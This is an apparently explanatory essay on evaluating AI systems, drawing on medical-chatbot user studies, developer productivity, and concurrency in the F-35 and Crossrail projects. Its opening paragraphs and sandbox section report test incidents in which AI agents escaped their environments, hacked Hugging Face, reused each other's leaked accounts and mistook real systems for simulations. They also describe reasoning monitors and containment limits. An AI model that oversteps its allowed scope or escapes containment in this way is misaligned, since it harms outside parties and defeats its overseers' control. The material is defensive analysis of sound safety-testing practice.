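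OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in all tool-using tests of its more capable models. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7–13 July, which leaves out the warning signs in May.

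The incidents also spoiled the tests as measurements. In AISI's exercise, 17 of the 19 actions came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. Those shares of runs, 21% and 3%, are not reliable rates because the runs were not independent. One agent had left accounts and files in public, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, agents with separate tasks pooled their discoveries. A score meant to describe one agent working alone may then include the work of many, and the arithmetic for eight runs in a row no longer applies.

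These rates are not forecasts for released products. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction also suggests that released products would have lower rates, though both are the developers' own claims. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at scale. If a behaviour occurs in one in 100 runs without safeguards and one in 10,000 with them, a million runs with safeguards will still produce about a hundred cases.

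### Simulated tools, replicas and live access

Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. The shop faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale when it decides whether to simulate the agent's tools, build a full replica of its own systems or give the agent restricted access to the real ones.

| | Realism | Cost | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
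| Simulated tools | Lowest: the agent meets only the behaviour that a programmer thought of | Low: the shop can run thousands of cases overnight | Almost none, if the agent has no other connections |
| Full replica | High: real software with invented customers, though it drifts away from the original | High: the shop must build it and update it after every change | Low while the isolation holds; copied customer records could leak |
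| Restricted live access | Highest: real payments, delays and errors | Low to build, but every run needs supervision | Real, up to whatever limit the shop can enforce |

Simulated tools work well for rare and awkward cases, such as a lost confirmation, because a programmer can trigger them on demand. A replica is better for finding faults that no programmer has noticed, because it runs the shop's actual order and refund software.

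Test results from a replica can still be misleading if the agent recognises the replica. The agent may take risks that it would avoid in the real shop, or behave better than usual because it expects a tester to be watching. Realistic names, dates and order histories reduce this problem but can't rule it out. Agents can also mistake real systems for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, and AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

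Restricted live access can be fairly safe if the limits don't depend on the agent. Suppose twenty employees buy shoes with the shop's money and ask for refunds. The agent's payment account holds $500, and the mail server delivers only to those twenty addresses. The shop can't lose more than $500 in refunds, however badly the agent behaves. A limit that existed only in the agent's instructions would hold only as long as the agent followed them. AISI concludes from its incident that containment should not rely on a model choosing to respect its boundaries. Clear instructions are still worth including because they take little effort to write. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope.

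The shop should also test the isolation. Before each series of runs, someone can try to reach an outside address, the real payment system and a real customer's inbox from inside the test environment, and confirm that every attempt fails. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, whose sandbox had already passed its tests. An agent with powerful tools therefore also needs monitoring that can stop a run.

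One test can combine the three approaches. The agent might read live orders and stock levels, which change in ways that no replica captures, while its refunds go to the payment company's test service. An agent that can read customer records can leak them over an open connection, so the shop would block every connection the test doesn't need. It could then use a few supervised runs with real payments to check what the test service can't reproduce, such as a bank that takes three days to reject a refund.

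## Testing with the people who will use the system

Twenty employees who claim refunds paid with the shop's money will test the payment path realistically, but they are poor substitutes for customers because they know what the agent can do and what information it needs. A customer may leave out the order number, complain about "rubbish quality" without mentioning the split seam, or stop reading before the line that asks for a photograph. The approver may also check her two-hundredth case of the day less carefully than her first. Customers and approvers are components of the AI system, so a test without them relies on stand-ins, which can be wrong just as a stand-in for the payment system can.

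### Medical advice from a chatbot

A medical study shows how much users can change a result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios and asked them to respond as if they had the symptoms at home. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

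Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. Bean and colleagues also gave the three models the scenarios and questions directly.

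| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Better than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means the control group named one at most about 48% of the time. A buyer who tested only the models would have expected a chatbot to help people greatly with this task. One who tested the chatbot with users but without a control group might have blamed the low scores on difficult scenarios.

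The scoring may exaggerate the first gap. An answer counted as correct if at least one condition in it was relevant, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The scores for choosing a course of action do not have this problem, because everyone had to pick one of five options. The models' lead over their users was smaller on that task, at about 12 points.

### Where the information was lost

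Performance fell in two steps of roughly similar size. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one.

The first loss occurred partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Users mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made mistakes. Two people described bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

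The second loss occurred because users often did not adopt a correct suggestion. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. In the participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, so people chose among the suggestions only slightly better than at random.

If participants rarely thought of a relevant condition that the chatbot hadn't mentioned, the two stages multiply as follows:

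69% × 50% ≈ 34.5%

A better model might raise the first figure to 95%. If users still adopted a correct suggestion only half the time, the result would be about 48%, no better than the control group. The developer would also have to help people recognise the right answer, perhaps by making the chatbot offer fewer possibilities and explain which is most urgent.

Doctors reduce the first loss by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice. The shop can do the same by sending its agent a first message with no order number and checking whether it asks for one. For a sample of real conversations,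 the shop should also record whether the customer supplied the necessary facts, whether the agent gave the right answer, and whether the customer then did the right thing.

### Newer models and other users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now two years old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using these models would also do better. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with 2026 models.

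The closest recent trial is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), in which 802 US adults used the Google Health app to prepare for a medical appointment. Some talked to an agent that followed a structured workflow, gathering the patient's background and building a list of questions for the doctor. Others talked to a chatbot built on the same model but given minimal instructions. The structured agent did better in blinded ratings by clinicians and in the patients' own reports. For example, 98.9% of its conversations fitted the patient's health context, compared with 90.4% for the plain chatbot. This supports the idea that a system can reduce the first loss by asking better questions. However, both groups used AI, so the trial can't show whether either was better prepared than people without it.

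Other recent work tests newer systems without human participants. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health product on scripted cases and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) then compared test formats. Five newer models averaged 63.6% in an exam-like format and 70.1% when the messages resembled a patient's and the models could answer freely. Realistic wording is therefore worthwhile even without human participants, but such a test can't measure whether a patient would follow the advice.

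Some users benefit from access to a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly gave half of 68 medical students access to one. Those students chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone. A company therefore needs to test with the kind of people who will use its product, on the tasks they will do.

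The surroundings also affect how well a system works. In 2020, Beede and colleagues at Google described an early case from their study of a system that screened photographs of patients' eyes for diabetic damage in Thai clinics. Nurses often had to take the photographs in poor light, and the system rejected many of them. Slow internet connections also delayed the screening. A laboratory test on good photographs could not have revealed either problem, because it would have left out the room, the network and the queue of patients.

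### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow. Bean and colleagues ran three small pilots, then spent eight weeks collecting data. They published the results 16 months later. They replaced 98 participants because the models failed to respond in time. Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, before staff time and recruitment fees. For a company that changes its model every month, eight weeks of data collection is a bigger obstacle than that cost.

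Simulated users, like the customers in *τ-bench*, can hold hundreds of conversations overnight. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) recommends simulated consultations as a scalable step before costly human studies.

Bean and colleagues tested how well simulated patients predict real ones. They gave a language model each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and let it consult the same three models. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Both figures were well above those for real participants.

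The simulated patients also varied far less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. Their scores were a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. For choosing a course of action, when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, Bean and colleagues found no relationship between the two groups' scores.

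This evidence comes from one set of instructions for the simulated patient and only ten scenarios, so the estimates are imprecise. For example, the ten-point difference for GPT-4o's users could correspond to anywhere from about one to six points among real people. Better simulations may predict people more accurately, but a developer would have to show that they do so for its own product.

Simulated users are more reliable for comparing groups that all face the same simulation. *MedRoundsQA* reports that resident physicians correctly diagnosed 48% of 60 difficult cases by questioning a simulated patient, while AI models averaged 27%. A fault in the simulation is less likely to explain the gap because both groups questioned the same simulated patient, though the simulation could still suit one group's style of questioning better.

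The shop can check its simulated customers against real ones, just as it checks its substitute payment system. Suppose 40% of real customers leave the order number out of their first message, but only 5% of simulated customers do. The simulation would then make the agent look better than it is, so the shop should correct the simulation before trusting the scores. It can use simulated customers to find crashes and repeat old tests after each change, then read a few dozen real conversations before a larger release. Shadow running, in which a new version handles live messages but its replies aren't sent, can't replace those conversations because customers can't respond to replies they never see.

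### When one part of the work gets faster

An AI system also affects colleagues who never use it themselves, because they have to handle what it produces. Let f be the share of a job's time that AI speeds up, and k the factor by which it does so. If the remaining work stays the same and people do the steps one after another, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

Suppose a clerk spends ten minutes on a refund claim, four of them looking up the policy and drafting a reply. If an AI agent does those four minutes of work three times as fast, they shrink to 1 minute 20 seconds. The whole claim then takes 7 minutes 20 seconds, so the clerk works about 1.36 times as fast. Even if the agent did its part instantly, the other six minutes would limit the speedup to about 1.67 times. A component test of the agent would correctly measure a threefold improvement, but cutting two-thirds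 of the clerks based on that figure would soon create a backlog.

Software development shows a similar pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers to estimate how AI tools affected each stage of their work. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request asks colleagues to review changes and merge them into the project. The table compares autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, with interactive agents, which write and edit code under the developer's supervision.

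| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The headline figures in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* are 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases. The 180% includes agents that work without supervision, while the 30% excludes them because they can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases did.

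Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work at later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Their model shows how severe the limit can be. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more material from the stage before. If human effort stays fixed, an unlimited supply of material multiplies the stage's output by at most

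(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, even infinite code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

Their estimates are less certain than a randomised trial's, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and may have done so when they were about to become busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by studying Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits after adoption. The interactive agents had a much larger effect than that on commits, but not on releases. Agents also tend to write wordier code, which inflates the line count. Releases, in turn, don't measure how much people use the software. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in their first three months did not.

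### Reviewers under load

The formula assumes that the rest of the work doesn't grow, but at one software company it did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a firm whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Not all of that increase was due to AI, and the study's main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46.

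The company's pull requests rose 3.1 times while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had also grown, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review spread from about 19% to 84%.

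The target counted merged pull requests, so it captured the extra output but not the lighter review. The lighter review may have done little harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But they warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may see different effects.

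The shop's approvers could face the same pressure. Suppose the agent sends 600 large refunds a day to five approvers who each work eight hours, which gives them four minutes per refund. If the number of refunds doubles and the shop hires nobody, they have two minutes. An approver who missed 5% of wrong refunds with four minutes for each may miss many more with two, so the shop needs to measure her miss rate at the volume it plans to reach.

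Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, propose a six-stage procedure for tests of this kind. It starts from the concerns of people in the workplace instead of whatever data the developers already have. Their own example is a school that worries about teachers and pupils relying too heavily on a chatbot. Applied to the approvers, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Document it produces | What the shop does |
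|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Context brief | Learns that approvers worry about agreeing without reading |
| Identify | Evaluation design plan | Decides to plant wrong refunds among real ones and time each decision |
| Represent | Evaluation execution plan | Runs the test for two weeks at the planned volume, with new and experienced approvers |
| Compare | Findings synthesis report | Compares the miss rate with the time spent per case |
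| Learn | Stakeholder insights brief | Tells managers how many cases one approver can check properly in a day |
| Extend | Continuous monitoring plan | Plants a few wrong refunds every month after release |

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many teams may be unable to test in real settings on their own, because it can require large and varied groups of people over a long period. The approver test needs far fewer resources. The shop already employs the approvers, and reviewing each planted refund takes them only a few minutes. The shop loses no money to these refunds as long as it blocks them from paying out.

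## Starting construction before testing is finished

The shop can test its approvers in two weeks, but a trial with real customers can take months. Waiting costs money, because staff and suppliers stand idle and customers go without the product. Managers therefore often choose concurrency, which means building, buying or releasing something before they have finished testing it. This saves time if the tests find no serious fault, but otherwise the company has to correct every unit it has already built.

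### The overlap rule

Let V be the value of the time saved, p the chance that testing reveals a fault, c the cost of correcting one finished unit, and n the number of units already built when the fault appears. Overlap pays only while

V > p × c × n

Suppose that starting early saves $120 million, the chance of a fault is 40%, and each finished unit would cost $5 million to correct. Each unit built early then adds $2 million to the expected cost, so starting early saves money only if fewer than 60 units are built early. Strictly, c is the *extra* cost of correcting a finished unit compared with building it correctly. If the better design would have added $2 million to the cost of each unit anyway, c is only $3 million and the limit rises to 100 units.

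The number of units built before testing ends depends on how long the tests take. A factory that makes five units a month and gets its test results after ten months has built 50 units by then. Its expected correction bill is $100 million, so it gains a net $20 million by starting early. If testing takes 14 months and the factory doesn't slow down, it has built 70 units, the expected bill is $140 million, and it loses a net $20 million by starting early.

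The rule also assumes the saving is certain, but a serious fault can leave finished units waiting for repair. If the fault would wipe out the saving, the expected saving is only $72 million (60% of $120 million) and the limit falls to 36 units. A complex product can also have many faults. Ten possible faults, each with a 10% chance of occurring and a correction cost of $5 million per unit, bring the expected correction cost to $5 million per unit. The limit is then 24 units, even if the saving is certain.

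Good test results raise the limit. If the first tests cut the chance of a fault from 40% to 10%, the factory can build up to 240 units before overlapping construction with testing stops being worthwhile. It therefore makes sense to build slowly at first and speed up as good results come in. The US military follows this principle on paper: it has a period of "low-rate" production before it formally decides whether to build at full rate.

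### The F-35 fighter

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US military and its allies. The Defense Department began the programme in 2001 and started production in 2006. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, objected early. In GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006), the auditors warned that the Department was investing heavily in the aircraft before flight tests had shown that it would perform as expected. In 2009 GAO set the purchasing plan beside the testing plan:

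| Year | Aircraft bought by then | Total cost | Flight tests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 14 | $3.6 billion | Under 1% |
| 2010 | 62 | $15.4 billion | 9% |
| 2012 | 241 | $42.5 billion | 62% |
| 2013 | 360 | $57.0 billion | 88% |
| 2014 | 506 | $72.3 billion | 100% |

The Department later postponed the purchase of more than 400 aircraft. But it also extended development, so the amount at risk hardly changed. In 2012 GAO reported that the Department still planned to buy 365 aircraft for $69 billion before developmental flight tests ended. By 2013, according to GAO, it planned to buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion, which was 71 fewer aircraft than in the 2009 plan for slightly more money.

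The Department had reason to hurry because it wanted the F-35 to replace several types of ageing aircraft, and every year of delay kept them in service. In 2013 the armed services were spending about $8 billion to extend the lives of existing aircraft and buy others because the F-35 was late. In the overlap rule, V stands for costs like these. The plan also relied on other methods to replace much of the flight testing, although GAO's auditors pointed out in 2009 that nobody had yet shown this could work on such a scale.

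Correction costs began in 2011, when the programme incurred an estimated $373 million to retrofit aircraft it had already built, GAO reported. It also reported that the first four production contracts covered 63 aircraft. If all the retrofits were on those 63, the average cost was $5.9 million per aircraft, close to the invented $5 million above. Aviation Week's *GAO Estimates F-35 Retrofit Costs At $1.7B* gives a much larger total in its headline, though its opening puts rework on the first lots at nearly $1 billion.

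Even $1.7 billion is less than half of one per cent of the programme's estimated cost of $395.7 billion in 2012, so the retrofits alone don't show that the overlap was a bad decision. But GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) lists concurrency, along with inadequate knowledge of the aircraft's technology and design, as a major driver of the programme's delays and cost growth. The estimate rose by $162.7 billion between 2001 and 2012. GAO has not worked out how much of that increase came from concurrency, or how much time the overlap saved.

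A fault can also cost money because nobody corrects it. In 2008 Lockheed Martin discovered that the F-35's cooling system needed more air pressure from the engine than expected. It asked for a change to the engine in 2013, but officials decided it was too late because they had already finished designing and verifying the engine. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) reports that the extra wear on the engine has added $38 billion to the aircraft's estimated lifetime cost, about a hundred times the retrofit bill of 2011. This isn't purely a cost of building aircraft early, but it shows that c has to include the cost of living with a fault when correcting it would be too expensive.

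### The full-rate decision

The decision to build at full rate was originally due in March 2012. It depended on results from operational tests, which check whether an aircraft works in realistic missions. Some missions involved combinations of modern threats that the Department couldn't recreate with real aircraft, so it needed a simulator, which was years late. In early 2022 the simulator still had 32 faults that the programme had to fix before testers could use it. Testers ran the last 64 test scenarios in September 2023.

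Lockheed Martin kept delivering aircraft before the tests were finished, with 142 in 2021 and 141 in 2022. Defense One (2022) quotes GAO's warning that the risk of higher retrofit costs grows with each aircraft built before operational testing is complete. By the time the Department approved full-rate production in March 2024, contractors had delivered over 990 aircraft to the United States and its allies, and the factories had been running at or near the full rate for years. The decision was supposed to be a checkpoint before full-rate production, but by then it could do little to limit how many aircraft might need correction.

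When Lockheed Martin delivers an F-35 that doesn't fully meet the contract, it has to request a "major variance". GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that the programme had recorded 830 different variances by March 2025, of which 475 remained open, some after 15 years. Programme officials attribute them largely to the deliberate choice to develop and produce the aircraft at the same time. Durability tests, which simulate years of use to find parts that crack or corrode too early, revealed many of them. These tests take so long that waiting for all of them would have delayed the aircraft considerably.

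The officials also told the auditors that most of the variances carried little risk, but couldn't supply data to support this. The details were spread across hundreds of documents, and nobody had added up the costs. Without those figures, the programme couldn't have applied the overlap rule.

### The same pattern in an upgrade

The F-35 programme repeated the pattern with Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), an upgrade to the aircraft's processor, memory and software that now costs $1.9 billion. The programme planned to deliver the first aircraft with TR-3 in July 2023. The first airworthiness flight took place in January 2023, about a year late, because the software had been crashing too often for safe flight. The flight revealed further software problems that laboratory tests had missed. A month later, workers installed the first TR-3 kit in an aircraft on the production line.

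The programme went ahead to help keep TR-3 on schedule. It had also concluded in January that the hardware was good enough, and it expected the software to catch up in the six months before delivery. Dividing the risk this way was reasonable in principle, since fixing software doesn't usually require taking an aircraft apart. But the hardware was less ready than it seemed. The main processor sometimes failed to start, and its supplier delivered it late and with quality problems. By February 2024 the supplier had delivered only about 61% of the processor sets.

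Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft by reusing eight sets of TR-3 hardware. Workers installed each set in one aircraft, removed it before that aircraft was finished and installed it in the next. The software remained unstable, and some test pilots had to restart their radar and electronic warfare systems in flight. The US military refused to accept aircraft without working TR-3 equipment, so Lockheed Martin parked them at its factories.

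Building those aircraft early saved less time than it appeared to. Officials expected that clearing the backlog would take about a year after the software was ready, even if they certified 20 aircraft a month instead of the usual 13. Parking so many aircraft together also meant that a single storm or fire could damage many of them.

In July 2024 the Department changed its mind and began to accept aircraft that could not fight. Officials said that leaving potentially more than 100 aircraft parked at contractors' sites was too risky, that pilots could use the aircraft for training, and that Lockheed Martin could keep working on the software in the meantime. These are sensible reasons to accept aircraft that have already been built, but they don't justify having built so many. By May 2025 the Department had accepted 174. It was withholding about $5 million for each, roughly $870 million in total,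 and would release part of the money as Lockheed Martin met certain conditions.

Lockheed Martin expects to begin delivering combat-capable aircraft with TR-3 in 2026, three years behind the original plan. All 110 aircraft it delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. Officials named TR-3 as the main cause, though shortages of other parts also contributed. The auditors recommended that the Department check how many aircraft Lockheed Martin can deliver before deciding how many to buy, but acknowledged that changing agreed quantities can cost money.

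### Crossrail's fixed date

Crossrail, now the Elizabeth line, is a railway that runs east to west under London, with 26 miles of new tunnels. In 2010 its sponsors, the Department for Transport and Transport for London, agreed with Crossrail Ltd, the company building it, that the central section would open in December 2018. *Completing Crossrail* (2019), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, describes how meeting that date came to dominate the company's decisions.

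To meet it, Crossrail Ltd planned overlapping phases of work. Builders would construct stations while others bored and fitted out the tunnels, and engineers would then install the railway's systems before the stations were finished. The company divided this work among 36 main contracts, many of which depended on one another. For example, track layers couldn't start in a tunnel until the station builders gave them access.

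Crossrail Ltd bore the risk of these connections itself, so if one contractor finished late, the company had to compensate the others that were waiting. Settling such claims cost £936 million between 2013 and 2018. The simple rule leaves out this cost of overlap on a building site. A delay in one place can force the company to pay for idle workers in several others, even when nobody has built anything wrongly.

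As work fell behind, managers revised the schedule every year but kept the opening date. This left less time for the remaining work, which was mostly installing, connecting and testing the systems. In February 2018 Crossrail Ltd's programme director told the sponsors that the schedule had always been "ambitious and intended to drive behaviour". He said that combining the main contractors' own programmes would give an end date in 2020. The NAO accepts that pressure to meet deadlines can be useful, but Crossrail Ltd had no realistic plan alongside the ambitious one, so it couldn't tell how far behind it was.

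Compressing the work also made it more expensive. Siemens, which supplied communications and control equipment, had planned for about 30 technicians to test the equipment one station at a time. Because the stations were late and the deadline stayed the same, Siemens needed 144 technicians by August 2018 and could find only 88. The forecast cost of the contract for track and tunnel systems rose from £532 million in February 2017 to £956 million in December 2018, partly because the company tried to speed up the work.

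### Testing trains before the software was ready

The trains had to switch between three signalling systems along the route. Bombardier developed the onboard software, Siemens developed the signalling in the central section, and both were late. A failed electrical connection in October 2017 delayed tests with moving trains by another three months.

In early 2018 Crossrail Ltd tried to recover lost time by alternating between testing trains and building the railway. Builders had to stay out of the tunnels while trains ran, and testing stopped when they returned. The company hoped to find software faults while engineers still had time to correct them, which is normally a good reason to test early, but the software was so unfinished that the tests produced few meaningful results. The tests also took up time and space that the builders needed, which delayed the railway further.

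An early test is therefore worth running only if what it tests is ready enough to give an informative result. Let q be the chance of such a result, B the value of getting it early, and A the cost of the time and space that the test takes from other work. The test is worth running if q × B is greater than A. Suppose an early result is worth £10 million, and the test keeps builders away for a week, which costs £3 million. The chance of an informative result must then be more than 30%. At 10%, the test would cost £3 million and return £1 million on average.

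A cheaper test can show whether a more expensive one is worth running. If two pieces of software can't exchange basic messages in a laboratory, there's little point in clearing a tunnel to see whether they work on a train. Mark Wild, who became Crossrail Ltd's chief executive in 2018, writes in APM's *Crossrail Project 2019 to 2023* (2023) that far too much construction, testing and integration took place in the railway itself, often 30 metres below the streets. In early 2019 his managers set up a team to combine the train and signalling software, and it delivered several versions of the software on schedule.

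TR-3 also took up scarce testing capacity. In early 2023 it occupied four of the F-35 programme's seven test aircraft, leaving three to test other new capabilities. But the TR-3 flights revealed faults that laboratory tests had missed, so testing unfinished software can be useful.

### From August 2018 to the opening

In August 2018, four months before the planned opening, Crossrail Ltd announced it would miss the date. It had publicly described the project as 95% complete. According to Wild, the true figure was much lower, because the 95% didn't properly account for connecting and testing everything. His team interviewed more than 100 leaders from the project and its suppliers in early 2019. Most said they had known the project would struggle to meet the date, but could see only their own part of it.

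The expected date and cost moved as follows:

| When | Expected opening of the central section | Cost or funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | December 2018 | £14.8 billion in funding |
| April 2019 | October 2020 to March 2021 | £17.6 billion in funding |
| July 2021 | January to June 2022 | £18.9 billion forecast cost |

NAO's *Crossrail* (2021) gives a forecast cost of £18.9 billion, 28% above the 2010 budget. Both figures exclude the trains and their depot. Crossrail's central section opened on 24 May 2022, almost three and a half years late.

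Wild calls the single fixed date the primary cause of the leaders' loss of touch with reality. He has an interest in blaming his predecessors' decisions, though the NAO's auditors also emphasise the date. The date can't be the whole explanation, because the new management replaced it with a six-month window in April 2019 and missed the end of that window by 14 months. The auditors found that the new plan was unachievable because the project was further from completion than Crossrail Ltd and the sponsors understood. The covid-19 pandemic added to the delay, and Crossrail Ltd attributed £228 million of later cost increases directly to the pandemic.

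Crossrail Ltd also used the pandemic to rearrange the remaining work. After construction stopped for about nine weeks in 2020, the company and its contractors planned periods set aside for round-the-clock building. Contractors had met about 30% of their milestones in 2019 and early 2020. From September 2020 to April 2021 they met about 90%, even though the sites had fewer than half as many workers in August 2020 as before the pandemic. Part of this improvement probably came from a more realistic schedule.

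Crossrail Ltd still overlapped some construction with testing in 2021, but by then it had a working railway to test, which it had not had in early 2018. On 10 May it began trial running, gradually increasing the number of trains through the tunnels to 12 an hour while builders continued work that wasn't critical to safety. The NAO's auditors warned that too much building at the same time could defeat the purpose of the trials. The company now had to agree all work on the tracks in advance with the railway's new operator.

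Transport for London's 2018 business plan assumed that opening late would cost it £600 million in revenue over five years, so managers were right to value time. Their mistake was to keep relying on overlap to save time after their contractors' own schedules showed that it no longer would.

### Computing contracts and launch dates

The same questions apply to the refund agent on a smaller scale. Suppose a provider offers the shop $60,000 off a three-year computing contract if it signs before the agent has finished its end-to-end tests. The discounted contract costs $900,000. If the agent fails its tests, the shop can resell only half of the capacity and loses $450,000. With a 20% chance of failure, the expected loss is $90,000. The discount helps only if the agent passes, which has an 80% chance, so its expected value is $48,000. This is less than the expected loss, so the shop should wait.

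If the shop can also pay the provider $15,000 for a right to cancel, it can sign early and come out $33,000 ahead on average. Ordering early would also be safer if the shop could use the capacity for other work, because less of the capacity's value would depend on one agent.

The shop can correct a thousand copies of the agent almost as easily as one, which makes releasing software early look cheaper than starting construction early. When it applies the overlap rule, the shop should also count the wrong refunds the agent could make before anyone notices the fault.

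An announced launch date can leave the shop too little time for testing, as it did for Crossrail. Suppose the shop promises customers that the agent will start on 1 December and allows four weeks for component tests, two for integration tests and three for end-to-end tests. If the component tests overrun by three weeks, the shop has no time left for the end-to-end tests. It could run the end-to-end tests alongside the component tests, but while the refund tool is unfinished, they might reveal as little as the train tests of early 2018 did.

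Wild recommends planning in "windows of uncertainty" instead of around a single date. He thinks managers should push their own teams towards an early date while making sure they can meet the later date they give outsiders. The shop could tell its staff to aim for 1 December and tell customers to expect the agent by the end of January. If it has already promised 1 December, it can launch an agent that only answers questions and keep the refund tool switched off until the tests are finished.

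## Growing from a pilot to full size

A shop that has launched a small, working agent to answer questions must then decide how to expand it. Chemical companies face the same decision after running a pilot plant, a small factory built to test a process. A company with a 1,000-litre reactor can build a 10,000-litre one or install nine more of the same size.

Enlarging one design usually looks cheaper. Engineers often estimate the cost with a simple formula:

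new cost = old cost × (new capacity ÷ old capacity)^k

Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, set the exponent k at 0.6 for enlarging a single production line and at 0.9 for adding parallel lines. With these values, ten times the capacity costs about 4.0 times as much in one large line and 7.9 times as much in ten small ones. The 0.6 is an average over many types of plant, for which k ranges from 0.33 to 1.39. When k is above 1, a larger plant costs more per unit of capacity.

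The saving also depends on the larger plant working. A single line with ten times the capacity loses its advantage in building cost per tonne if it produces less than half as much as ten small ones. A line with only twice the capacity has to produce at least 81% as much as two small ones to keep that advantage.

### What a pilot can miss

Some effects change with size. A reactor ten times as wide, deep and high as the pilot holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much wall. If the wall carries away the heat of the reaction, each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface it had in the pilot, so a mixture that stayed at a safe temperature there may overheat in the full-size reactor. Even a perfect test of the pilot would not reveal this, although an engineer could predict it with a calculation.

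Other effects take time to appear. Many plants recycle liquid, and trace impurities build up in it. If each pass adds one gram of an impurity and the plant removes 1% of the accumulated amount, the total eventually levels off at about 100 grams, but after 20 passes it is only 18 grams. A pilot that stops after 20 passes will miss most of the buildup and any corrosion that starts at 50 grams. Merrow and colleagues found that difficulties with impurities were a major reason costs were underestimated.

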